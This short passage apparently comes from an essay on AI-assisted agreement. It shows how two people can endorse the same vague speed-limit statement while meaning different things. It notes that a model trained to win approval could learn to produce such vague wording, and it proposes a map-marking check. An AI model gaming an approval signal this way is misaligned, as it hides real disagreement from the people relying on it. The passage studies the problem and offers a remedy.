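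Agreement on a text can hide the same problem as agreement on the bridge. Ann and Ben might both endorse the statement "The county should lower the limit wherever the lives saved justify the delay", with Ann expecting it to cover most of the county's roads and Ben hardly any. A model trained to win approval could learn to write sentences like this, because a vague statement gives people less to object to. One check would be to ask Ann and Ben, before they sign, to mark on a map the roads where they think the limit should change.
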